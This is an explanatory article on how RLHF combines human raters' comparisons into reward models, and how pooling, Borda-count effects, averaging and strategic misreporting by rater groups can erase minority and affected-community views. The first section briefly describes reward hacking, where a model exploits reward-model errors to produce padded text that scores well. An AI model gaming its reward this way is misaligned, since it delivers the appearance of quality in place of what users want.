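# Representing minority raters and affected communities when human feedback is aggregated to train AI

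## How rater judgments shape a model, and what raters are for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mainly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. These people, called raters, annotators or labelers, typically read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers turn many thousands of these choices into a scoring rule, then train the model to produce responses that score highly.

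Raters often disagree, sometimes because one of them was careless and sometimes because they hold different values. People affected by an AI system's behavior may never rate it. How a developer recruits and pays raters, checks their work and combines their choices therefore affects whose views the finished model reflects. Research on the problem draws on machine learning, statistics, political philosophy and social choice theory, which is the study of rules for making collective decisions.

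### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers written by people, which teaches it to follow instructions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give three reasons for training it further: good example answers are expensive, qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer to copy, and most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

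The survey includes a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. The record shows the choice but not the reason, which could have been the answer's accuracy, caution or length.

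To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

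Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these chances, so comparisons alone can't measure how good a rater thinks a response is in absolute terms.

The scores come from a reward model. Developers commonly build one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its last layer and adding a new one that outputs a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. With $n$ comparisons, where $y_{w,i}$ is the response that the rater chose in comparison $i$ and $y_{l,i}$ the one the rater rejected, the fitted reward model is:

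$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

This formula has no term for the rater. Liu and colleagues point out that it treats every comparison as if all raters formed preferences in the same way, and that when they do not, a minority's views can disappear from the result.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probabilities before this step began. Training then aims at:

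$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the average reward, and the right-hand term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and $\tau$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Developers need the penalty because a reward model is only an estimate. It can be badly wrong about responses unlike those the raters saw, and training without the penalty will push the model toward such responses. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it often produces padded or repetitive text that scores well but that people dislike.

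The best achievable policy under this objective is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher. With $\tau = 1$, the trained model gives the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often; with $\tau = 0.25$, about 55 times as often. A modest difference in scores can therefore mean that users almost never see the lower-scoring response. Developers who use direct preference optimization skip the reward model and fit the language model's own probabilities directly to the comparisons, under the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

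### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers studying training after the pretraining stage focused mostly on RLHF. It is now one component of that training among several. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised November 2026) covers it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. Such automatic checks help little with tone, offensiveness or political balance, on which groups of people tend to differ.

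AI models also do much of the comparing. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a comparison by a leading AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments have little noise but a lot of bias. This matters particularly for minorities because random errors cancel out as comparisons accumulate, whereas an AI model biased toward one group's preferences errs in the same direction every time, and collecting more of its judgments reinforces that bias. Some studies found that AI feedback matched human feedback on summarization and dialogue, but AI feedback can match the average human judgment and still be a poor match for a fifth of the population. Lambert concludes that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data, which companies still regard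 as a competitive advantage.

Models can also be trained using written principles. In constitutional AI, a technique Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using such principles, and an AI judge then picks whichever of two responses fits them better. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it treats as "the final authority on how we want Claude to be". Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that human workers on data platforms still do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior).

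Grading criteria, or rubrics, are the newer arrival. A rubric breaks the quality of a response into separate items. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator who asks for five obscure artifacts to exhibit; it has hard rules, such as exactly five artifacts from different cultures, and softer principles, such as engaging language. An AI judge scores a response on each item. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

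$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $c_k$ is a criterion, $s$ the response's score on it and $w_k$ its weight. Professionals write many of these lists. An experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on 402 prompts, using an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria per prompt as the reward. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write such standards. It also reports that Mercor, a training-data supplier, counts about 30,000 professionals at work on its platform each week. AI systems are taking over part of this work too. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on AI-generated rubrics and used the experts' rubrics only to evaluate it. Rubric training also depends heavily on the AI judge that applies the criteria, as *A Cheap Verifier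 is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges.

Rubrics and constitutions move human judgment earlier in the process and usually leave it to fewer people. A thousand raters may disagree about whether a blunt medical answer is better than a gentle one. If one physician writes "states the prognosis directly" into a rubric with a weight of five, that disagreement never reaches the training data. The questions about raters therefore also apply to the people who write rubrics and constitutions. Comparisons remain the best place to study these questions because they record raters' disagreements.

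### Cohesive minorities and affected communities

Two kinds of group can lose out when developers combine raters' judgments. A cohesive minority consists of fewer than half of the raters, who agree with one another and differ from the rest across many comparisons. An affected community consists of the people who bear the consequences of a system's behavior, whether or not they use or rate it.

A group can be a cohesive minority of raters without being an affected community, and vice versa. For example, a developer might hire raters in another country to train a model that helps officials decide claims for disability benefits. If a fifth of those raters trained as accountants and consistently prefer the response that demands more paperwork, they are a cohesive minority, but no decision the model influences will affect them. The claimants are an affected community, but none of them rates anything.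 Even if they did, they might well not form a cohesive minority, because some might want a quick decision and others a thorough one.

The two groups need different remedies. A developer who thinks the accountants deserve more say can give their ratings more weight. The claimants gave no ratings to reweight, so someone has to ask them for their views.

A small worked case will serve for comparing the methods of combining judgments. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Of the raters, 80% belong to a majority and 20% to a cohesive minority, and each group places the following values on the responses, on a scale from 0 to 1:

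| Group | Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Minority | 20% | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

A user might ask for help planning a funeral. Response A follows the majority's customs, B covers what the two traditions share, and C follows the minority's customs. The average satisfaction score across all raters is 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. But A scores 0 with the minority, while B scores 0.6 with each group.

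Unlike real data, the table puts both groups' values on one scale, so a 0.6 means as much to one group as to the other. It also shows the values themselves, whereas a real developer sees only which response each rater chose. Even with this information, the developer could not tell from the numbers alone whether the model should learn to give A or B, because that depends on why the developer asked the raters.

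### What raters are for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne (2026) argues that developers have largely not examined what raters are for. He distinguishes three roles a rater can play: extension, evidence and authority. He shows that each role calls for different choices in recruiting raters, wording questions, and validating and combining answers.

**Extension.** A rater may extend the developer's own judgment to cases that the developer has no time to consider. The rater's task is then to answer as the developer would, and a developer who thinks a rater got a case wrong has no reason not to overrule the answer. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, says that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". OpenAI selected raters partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft threshold of 75%.

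For this role, a developer should pick people who are likely to reproduce its judgments and drop those who diverge too far. A suitable question for them is "Which best fits company policy?" To validate the ratings, the developer can include test items whose answers it has fixed in advance (gold questions) or measure how often raters agree with one another. Because every rater is trying to match the developer's judgment, it can treat disagreement as noise and record a plain yes or no. A minority has no claim to extra weight here, and Coyne regards worries about representation as misplaced when raters are used this way. In the funeral case, if the developer wants the model to give A, the 20% who choose C have misread their instructions.

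**Evidence.** A rater may instead tell the developer something it does not know. The developer then has a reason to change its mind when raters disagree with it, as it would with any well-placed witness. Much depends on whether the evidence is about matters of fact or about a community's beliefs and preferences, a distinction Coyne draws.

For questions of fact, developers should recruit people who are in a position to know the answer, such as pharmacists for questions about doses, and ask them something like "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" Agreement among raters is a sensible check, since people who track the same fact ought to converge. A simple majority vote can also be defensible because, by Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right if raters judge independently and each is right more often than wrong. If each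 rater is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 raters is correct about 98% of the time.

The theorem does not apply when most raters lack the same piece of knowledge, because their errors are not independent. Suppose the question is whether response A would hurt a mourner from the minority tradition. Eighty out of a hundred raters may see nothing wrong with it, and all eighty may be mistaken for the same reason. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given social position often know things about it that outsiders miss. In such a case the developer needs a wide range of raters, which is not the same as matching the population's proportions, and it may have good reason to weight ratings by group. The minority's claim to extra weight rests on what its members know, so it covers only the questions they know more about.

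When a developer wants to learn a community's preferences, the raters serve as the sample in an opinion poll. They need no special expertise, but they should be representative of the community or unusually good at judging what its members think. A suitable question is "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" The developer can't use gold questions to check the raters, because it doesn't have the answers, and low agreement among raters is not a sign of failure, because the community may really be divided. The developer should record percentages, because a single verdict of "inoffensive" would hide, for example, that 20% of people disagree with the other 80%. Group weights can correct a sample in which the minority is too small, but they don't justify counting the minority above its true share, since that would misreport the community.

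**Authority.** In the remaining role, raters have a say in the decision itself. Their judgments count because of who they are, and give the developer a reason to act whether or not they persuade it that something is true. A single contract worker has no such standing. Coyne argues that a group of raters might have it if the group is a random or representative selection of the general population and the developer consents to be bound by its judgments. He likens such a group to a "mini-legislature".

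Recruiting by lot or by representative sampling is essential here because it gives raters their claim to be heard. Questions should make clear what effect the answers will have, as in "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?", or address raters as representatives of the community. Developers should not use gold questions or agreement scores, because removing raters for unexpected answers would be like dismissing legislators for how they voted.

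This role leaves the most questions open about minorities. Coyne takes majority rule as the default starting point, partly because people who lose one vote can expect to win others. A cohesive minority cannot expect that. In the funeral case, the majority ranks the responses A, B, C and the minority ranks them C, B, A, so the minority loses all three pairings, and by definition it will keep losing on many other prompts. The usual argument for accepting a majority's decision is therefore weakest for these raters. Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt majority rule, allows that the authority model may call for weighting by group, and mentions the view that minorities should have some influence even where their numbers alone would not give it to them. He does not derive a weight, and says that choosing an aggregation method requires further moral argument.

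### Can a developer's own raters hold authority?

Coyne argues that raters could have some authority over a developer even though the developer designs the whole process and the raters answer to it. Organizations with authority regularly create roles that hold some of it independently. Governments, for example, set up agencies that make decisions independently, and some of those agencies supervise the government itself. A developer chooses the values that raters will consider and the rule for combining their answers, but it can in principle avoid interfering once the process is running.

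The reply shows that such an arrangement is possible, not that any group of raters has it. An independent agency usually has a legal mandate and officials whom the government cannot dismiss at will. Ordinary rating work is very different. 凤凰网 describes a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who wrote model answers and grading criteria through Mercor. Her managers called the AI developer only "the client" and did not tell her what the project was for, and it was canceled within days of her starting. Someone in that position can supply useful evidence, but she can hardly set rules for a company whose name she does not know. Payment itself may also pull raters toward the payer's opinion, and how far it does so matters for their evidence as much as for their authority.

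A developer might advertise its raters as the voice of the public while screening them for agreement with its staff. Coyne considers this flatly inconsistent, because the screening removes the independence that the raters' authority depends on. Coyne also warns that it lets a developer appear to hand over responsibility for harm while keeping nearly all the control. The roles of evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are drawn at random from the public.

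### Splitting the judgment into dimensions

A rater who chooses between two responses is usually answering several questions at once, as the PRISM participant did about the South African president. Coyne's main practical advice is to take them apart and to build a separate process, with its own raters and instructions, for each dimension. His examples match roles to tasks:

- Whether a model should sound excited or neutral is largely the developer's own business, so raters can extend its judgment.
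- Whether a medication dose is correct calls for evidence about facts.
- Whether it is offensive to reproduce certain words from popular songs calls for evidence about community standards.
- Whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer calls for authority. The election has a factual answer, but the decision to state it or stay silent raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

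Broad labels such as "helpful" and "harmless" fail this test because each combines several standards. OpenAI told InstructGPT raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a rater could reasonably have taken that as a request to apply company policy, community opinion or a personal view. Coyne suspects that such confusion explains part of the low agreement that many rating projects report. If he is right, some apparent value conflicts between groups arise only because raters interpret the question differently, and clearer questions would remove them before anyone had to weigh one group against another.

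Separate processes require more money and computing power, and the developer eventually has to combine their results. If the style raters favor one response and the offensiveness raters another, the developer needs a way to weight the two dimensions. Coyne answers that a single pipeline already contains such a weighting, though a hidden one, and that developers can apply the same test to the choice of weights, asking whether it is a matter for extension, evidence or authority. This makes the weighting explicit, but someone must still decide which of the three applies, and at present that is the developer.

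## What happens to a minority when all ratings are pooled

The usual method fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. A cohesive minority's comparisons influence that fit, but whether the trained AI reflects the minority's views depends on how the fitting step combines the comparisons and how strongly reinforcement learning then optimizes for high scores.

### The average that a pooled reward model learns

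Take one prompt with two responses, A and B. Let $\eta_u$ be the share of comparisons that come from group $u$, and $p_u$ the probability that a member of the group prefers A. The fraction of all comparisons that favor A is then

$$\bar p = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u$$

Only the score gap $d = r(A) - r(B)$ affects the fit. The average log-likelihood of the data, and its slope, are

$$\ell(d) = \bar p \log \sigma(d) + (1-\bar p)\log \sigma(-d), \qquad \ell'(d) = \bar p - \sigma(d)$$

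The fit is best where the slope is zero, so $\sigma(d) = \bar p$, or $d = \log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$. The pooled model thus predicts the share-weighted average of the groups' preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also derives this result. The weights are shares of comparisons, so a group whose members each rate fewer prompts than other raters gets less weight than its share of raters.

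Suppose 70% of raters prefer A with probability 0.9, and the other 30% prefer it with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$, so the score gap is $\log(0.66/0.34) \approx 0.663$. If A and B start out equally likely, the trained model gives A $e^{0.663/\tau}$ times as often as B, where $\tau$ is the drift penalty. With $\tau = 0.1$, that is about 760 times, so users see A more than 99% of the time.

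The table repeats the calculation for other splits, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Majority's share | Pooled rate for A | Score gap | How often the model gives A, $\tau = 1$ | How often the model gives A, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 54% | 83% |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 58% | 96% |
| 70% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 66% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 74% | over 99.99% |

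With a penalty of 1, the model gives each response about as often as raters chose it, so the minority's choices remain visible. With a weak penalty, the same scores lead the model to give the majority's choice almost always. The minority's dissent still narrows the gap between the reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning with a weak penalty mostly removes its effect on the model's responses.

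### What a single reward costs a group

Chakraborty and colleagues measure a group's loss from pooling by its alignment gap, which is how much lower the model trained on pooled data scores than a model trained for that group alone. Both models are scored on the training objective (average reward minus the drift penalty), using the group's own rewards. In the 70/30 example with $\tau = 0.1$, the gap is about 2.19 points for the minority and about 0.002 for the majority.

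Their theorem gives a lower bound on the gap for a group $u$. In the notation used here, it is

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda\, \epsilon^2 (1-\eta_u)^2}{64\, \tau^2 L\, D^2}$$

The terms are:

- $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the comparisons.
- $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. Pick some other group $j$ as a reference point. Then $\epsilon$ is how much farther group $u$'s choice probabilities lie from $j$'s than those of any remaining group do. With only two groups it is simply the distance between them, which is 0.8 in the example.
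- $D$ is the largest size of the list of features from which the reward model computes a score. The theorem assumes that the score is a weighted sum of these features.
- $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features. It is zero, and the bound empty, if the weights can change in some direction without changing any score.
- $L$ limits how rare a response can be: the model must give every response with probability at least $1/L$.
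- $\tau$ is the drift penalty, which the paper writes as $\beta$.

The published statement has $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ without the squares. But its proof squares the result of an earlier lemma, corrected after two readers found a bug, and this gives the weaker bound above. A later step also omits the constants that make each model's probabilities add up to one. The formula is therefore more reliable for identifying what widens the gap than for estimating how large the gap is.

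The lemma's central step implies that the pooled choice probabilities differ from group $u$'s by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$. In the example, this bound is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$ for the minority, which equals the gap between the pooled probability of 0.66 and the minority's 0.1. For the majority, it is 0.24, the gap between 0.66 and 0.9. A group fares worse the smaller it is and the more its preferences differ from those of other groups.

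Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it rules out less than the name suggests, because they compare the shared model with one built for a single group. When two opposed groups must share a model, it will serve at least one of them worse than that group's own model would, however the developer combines their ratings.

Their experiments show the effect in actual reward models, though with simulated raters. They had GPT-4 play one group that wanted answers an elementary school student could follow and another that wanted answers only a PhD student could follow, then trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two. With equal groups, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. Most of the drop in accuracy for that group came by the time the first group was twice as large, when it fell to 49%. At ten to one it was 42%, worse than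 chance. Accuracy for the larger group stayed near 72%.

In a smaller test, the 80% majority wanted positive movie reviews and cared little about length, while the 20% minority wanted short reviews and cared little about sentiment. A short, positive review would have suited both groups, but the model trained on pooled data wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a max-min rule, which means training for whichever group is worst off.

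### Pooling as a Borda count

With three or more responses, a pooled reward model usually can't match every pairwise rate at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it instead ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. Here, a response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another response.

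The reason is visible in the fitting formula. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the best fit satisfies, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the fraction of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The right side is the response's total win rate. The left side rises with $r(a)$, so a response with a higher win rate must get a higher score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the result to direct preference optimization, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the Borda count.

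If all raters in the three-response example choose whichever response they value more, A beats both B and C 80% of the time, and B beats C 80% of the time. The Borda counts are 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, so A wins. In this case, A also has the highest average value, 0.8.

If all of the majority's values were divided by ten, its members would hardly care which funeral advice they get. They would value A, B and C at 0.1, 0.06 and 0, while the minority's values would stay at 0, 0.6 and 1. The averages would become 0.08 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.2 for C, which reverses the order. But every rater would make the same choices as before, so the pooled model would still rank A first. No method could do better from these data, because the two populations produce identical comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result that no amount of comparison data guarantees finding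 the response with the highest average value when raters' values differ in ways the data do not record.

Pooling matters most to minorities whose members care a great deal about the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but the low-income users depend on that information. Training on pooled ratings teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant, which helps the majority slightly and harms the minority badly.

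However, the same paper warns that giving full weight to intensity could be dangerous because it would favor people with the most extreme preferences. The Borda count limits their influence because it uses only where a response falls in each rater's own ranking, so a rater who finds a response intolerable affects the result no more than any other rater who ranks it last.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

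Real raters are not perfectly consistent, and their inconsistency partly reflects how strongly they feel. People who barely care choose almost at random, while people who care a lot nearly always choose the same way. Let $\beta$ measure how decisively raters choose, so that a rater who values one response more than another by $v$ picks it with probability $\sigma(\beta v)$. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the drift penalty.

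In the college chatbot example, the 80% of users with high incomes might value an answer that omits the grant at 0.55 and one that mentions it at 0.5, while the 20% with low incomes value them at 0 and 1. The answer that mentions the grant has the higher average value, 0.6 against 0.44. With $\beta = 5$, high-income users reject it only 56% of the time and low-income users almost never do, so it wins 55% of pooled comparisons. With $\beta = 20$, high-income users reject it 73% of the time and it wins only 42%. Users' values are the same in both cases, and the answer that meets the minority's need wins in the first only because the majority chooses more randomly.

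Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this kind of information loss can reduce users' average satisfaction, where satisfaction lies between 0 and 1. An alignment method's distortion is the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means users might get a quarter of the average satisfaction that was possible.

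They show that if each rater contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\kappa(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited raters. With $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5.

In the proof, 10% of raters value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 90% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.044. With $\beta = 5$, the pooled choices between any two responses split 50/50, so the data don't show which response is special, even though its average value is 0.1 and that of the others is 0.04. The minority's preference is about 23 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves each person's choice probability only nine times as far from one half, because the curve $\sigma$ flattens as the probability approaches its limit of 100%.

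Pooling does worse than this minimum. The bounds below are for large $\beta$.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF or direct preference optimization | Between about $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ | Grows at least exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |

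Nash learning from human feedback uses no reward model. It searches for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival policy within the drift limit. Its distortion equals the theoretical minimum.

The exponential figure comes from a case in which pooling favors the minority. Nearly everyone likes response C best, and most comparisons involve it, but the starting model almost never produces it, so the drift limit leaves a choice between A, which the majority likes a little, and B, which only a tiny minority likes. B's few supporters choose it firmly, so it beats C slightly more often than A does, which gives it the higher score. The trained model then gives almost everyone a response they value at zero. Gölz and colleagues obtained this result by letting the compared responses differ greatly from those the starting model tends to give, and they leave open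 how bad pooling can be when the two match.

Low distortion would not necessarily help a minority either, because distortion concerns only the average value. In the original three-response example, A has the highest average value and beats both rivals. Pooling and Nash learning both choose A with no distortion, but the minority values A at zero.

### The choice of comparisons

The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer asks raters to compare, because a response looks better when it is usually compared with weak ones. Shirali and colleagues examined how often this matters, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different political groups valued each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer changed for 136. Collecting more comparisons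 would not have prevented this, because the calculation already assumed unlimited data.

Pooling can even result in a response that no group likes much. In an example from the same paper, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. Whether they are a fair compromise or a dull one depends on how much the first two groups mind getting them, which is poorly recorded in the comparisons.

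### Averaging preference vectors

A developer could combine people's criteria instead of their choices. Researchers proposed this for Moral Machine, a project that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They described each outcome by a list of features, such as the number of pedestrians killed, and each person by a list of weights on those features, called a preference vector. An outcome's score for a person is the weighted sum of its features. They averaged the vectors to get one policy for everybody. Averaging two groups' weights in Shan and Shao's rubric formula would be similar.

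Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how often a minority would get its way under this rule. In their model, everyone in a group has the same preference vector, every vector has length 1, and the features of the outcomes being compared vary equally in all directions. The minority has share $a$, the majority has share $1-a$, and $f$ is the angle between their vectors. The groups disagree about a fraction $f/180°$ of all pairs of outcomes, which is half of them when the angle is 90 degrees.

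The averaged vector lies between the two groups' vectors, at some angle $g$ from the majority's. The minority wins a dispute when the averaged vector ranks the two outcomes as the minority does, and this happens in a fraction $g/f$ of disputes. Trigonometry gives

$$\tan g = \frac{a \sin f}{1 - a + a\cos f}$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $f = 90°$, $\tan g$ is $0.3/0.7$, so $g$ is about $23°$ and the minority wins 26% of disputes. The table gives other cases.

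| Angle between the groups | Won by a 20% minority | Won by a 30% minority | Won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 90° | 16% | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 12% | 21% | 34% |
| 150° | 6% | 13% | 26% |

When the two groups nearly agree, the minority wins disputes almost in proportion to its size. As they move apart, disputes become more common and the minority wins a smaller share of them, because the two groups' vectors increasingly cancel and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction. Averaging still treats the minority better than voting on each dispute would, since a united majority would win every vote.

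### Misreporting preferences

These figures assume that people report their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues also model the averaging rule as a game in which each group can report any preference vector and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true one.

In this game, whatever the minority reports, the majority can put the average exactly on its own true preferences by exaggerating in the direction opposite to the minority's pull. A minority with share $a$ can shift the average by at most $\arcsin\frac{a}{1-a}$ from the majority's report, which is 25 degrees for a 30% minority.

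A pair of reports is stable, or a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, if neither group could do better by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that a stable pair exists only when

$$f < 180° - \arcsin\frac{a}{1-a}$$

With a 30% minority, the two groups' reports are stable only if the angle between their true vectors is below about 155 degrees. In that case, the minority ends up reporting a vector at right angles to the majority's true one, the majority compensates, and the majority wins 100% of disputes. Above that angle, where the groups are close to opposite, no pair of reports is stable because each group always has a reason to change its answer. The limit is lower when the groups are closer in size. The argument that members need not coordinate is informal and rests on each person having the same incentive as the group.

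Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count invites similar behavior. Suppose the minority in the three-response example has grown to 40%. If everyone is honest, A wins with a Borda count of 0.6 against 0.5 for B. If the minority pretends to prefer B to C, B's count rises to 0.7 and B wins, which raises the minority's value from the winning response from 0 to 0.6. But the majority can respond by pretending to prefer C to B, which makes A win again.

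To do any of this, people need to know roughly what everyone else wants and how large the groups are. Paid raters working alone are unlikely to know either. The risk is greater in an open, public process, where an organized group could learn both.

Feffer and colleagues consider two other rules. In their model, taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the vector of one person picked at random also removes the incentive and gives the minority its proportional share on average. Economists have objected that this rule leaves too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle a real conflict of values, and suggest that people also need a way to discuss it.

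### Evidence from people's ratings

Researchers had noticed the problem before RLHF became common, in datasets where several people label the same text and the majority's label becomes the official answer. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared majority labels with individual raters' labels on eight tasks. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. When judging whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 raters scored below 0.3 against the majority label. When judging whether a text was positive, about a third of 1,481 raters had similarly low scores.

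They could compare social groups only on the second of these tasks. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The majority label therefore fitted many individuals badly, and fitted Black raters slightly worse than White raters on average. Some of the individuals it fitted badly may have been careless, and kappa can't be used to tell carelessness from a different point of view.

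Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for a different kind of loss. They asked 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups to judge AI responses to 107 questions drawn from local online discussions, on subjects such as language, religion and work. Each question had three responses, and three people judged each set. Participants marked each response as acceptable or not, without having to choose the best one, and briefly explained why.

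On 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. A rule that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others. In one of the paper's examples, some people would date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Participants' explanations suggest that discarded responses often reflected a coherent local or practical view.

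The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they judged (625 of 963). If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. Under a stricter standard, which requires all three people to accept a response, 23 of 107 prompts had two or more accepted responses. The study also assigned prompts without regard to ethnic group and trained no reward model, so it can't show that pooling silenced any particular community. It does show that when a rater has to choose between two responses and picks A over B, the record leaves out whether B was unacceptable or nearly as good. In the funeral example, both groups might accept a response like B.

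### When pooling is the right method

Pooling removes a minority's mistakes by the same arithmetic that erases its preferences. Suppose that in the 70/30 example, A states a correct medication dose and B a wrong one, and the 30% who usually choose B have misread the label. Pooling again gives A a lead of 0.66 points, and the trained model again gives A more than 99% of the time. Everyone wants that result here, including the 30%, and giving their choices more weight would only make the model more dangerous.

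Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which a model trained on pooled ratings ranks responses by their true average value. Each rater's value for a response can be split into the population's average and a personal deviation. For ordinary distributions such as the normal one, the ranking is correct if the deviations are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for every response. Slips of attention roughly meet this condition, but the deviations of a cohesive minority don't, because its members deviate in the same direction on the same responses.

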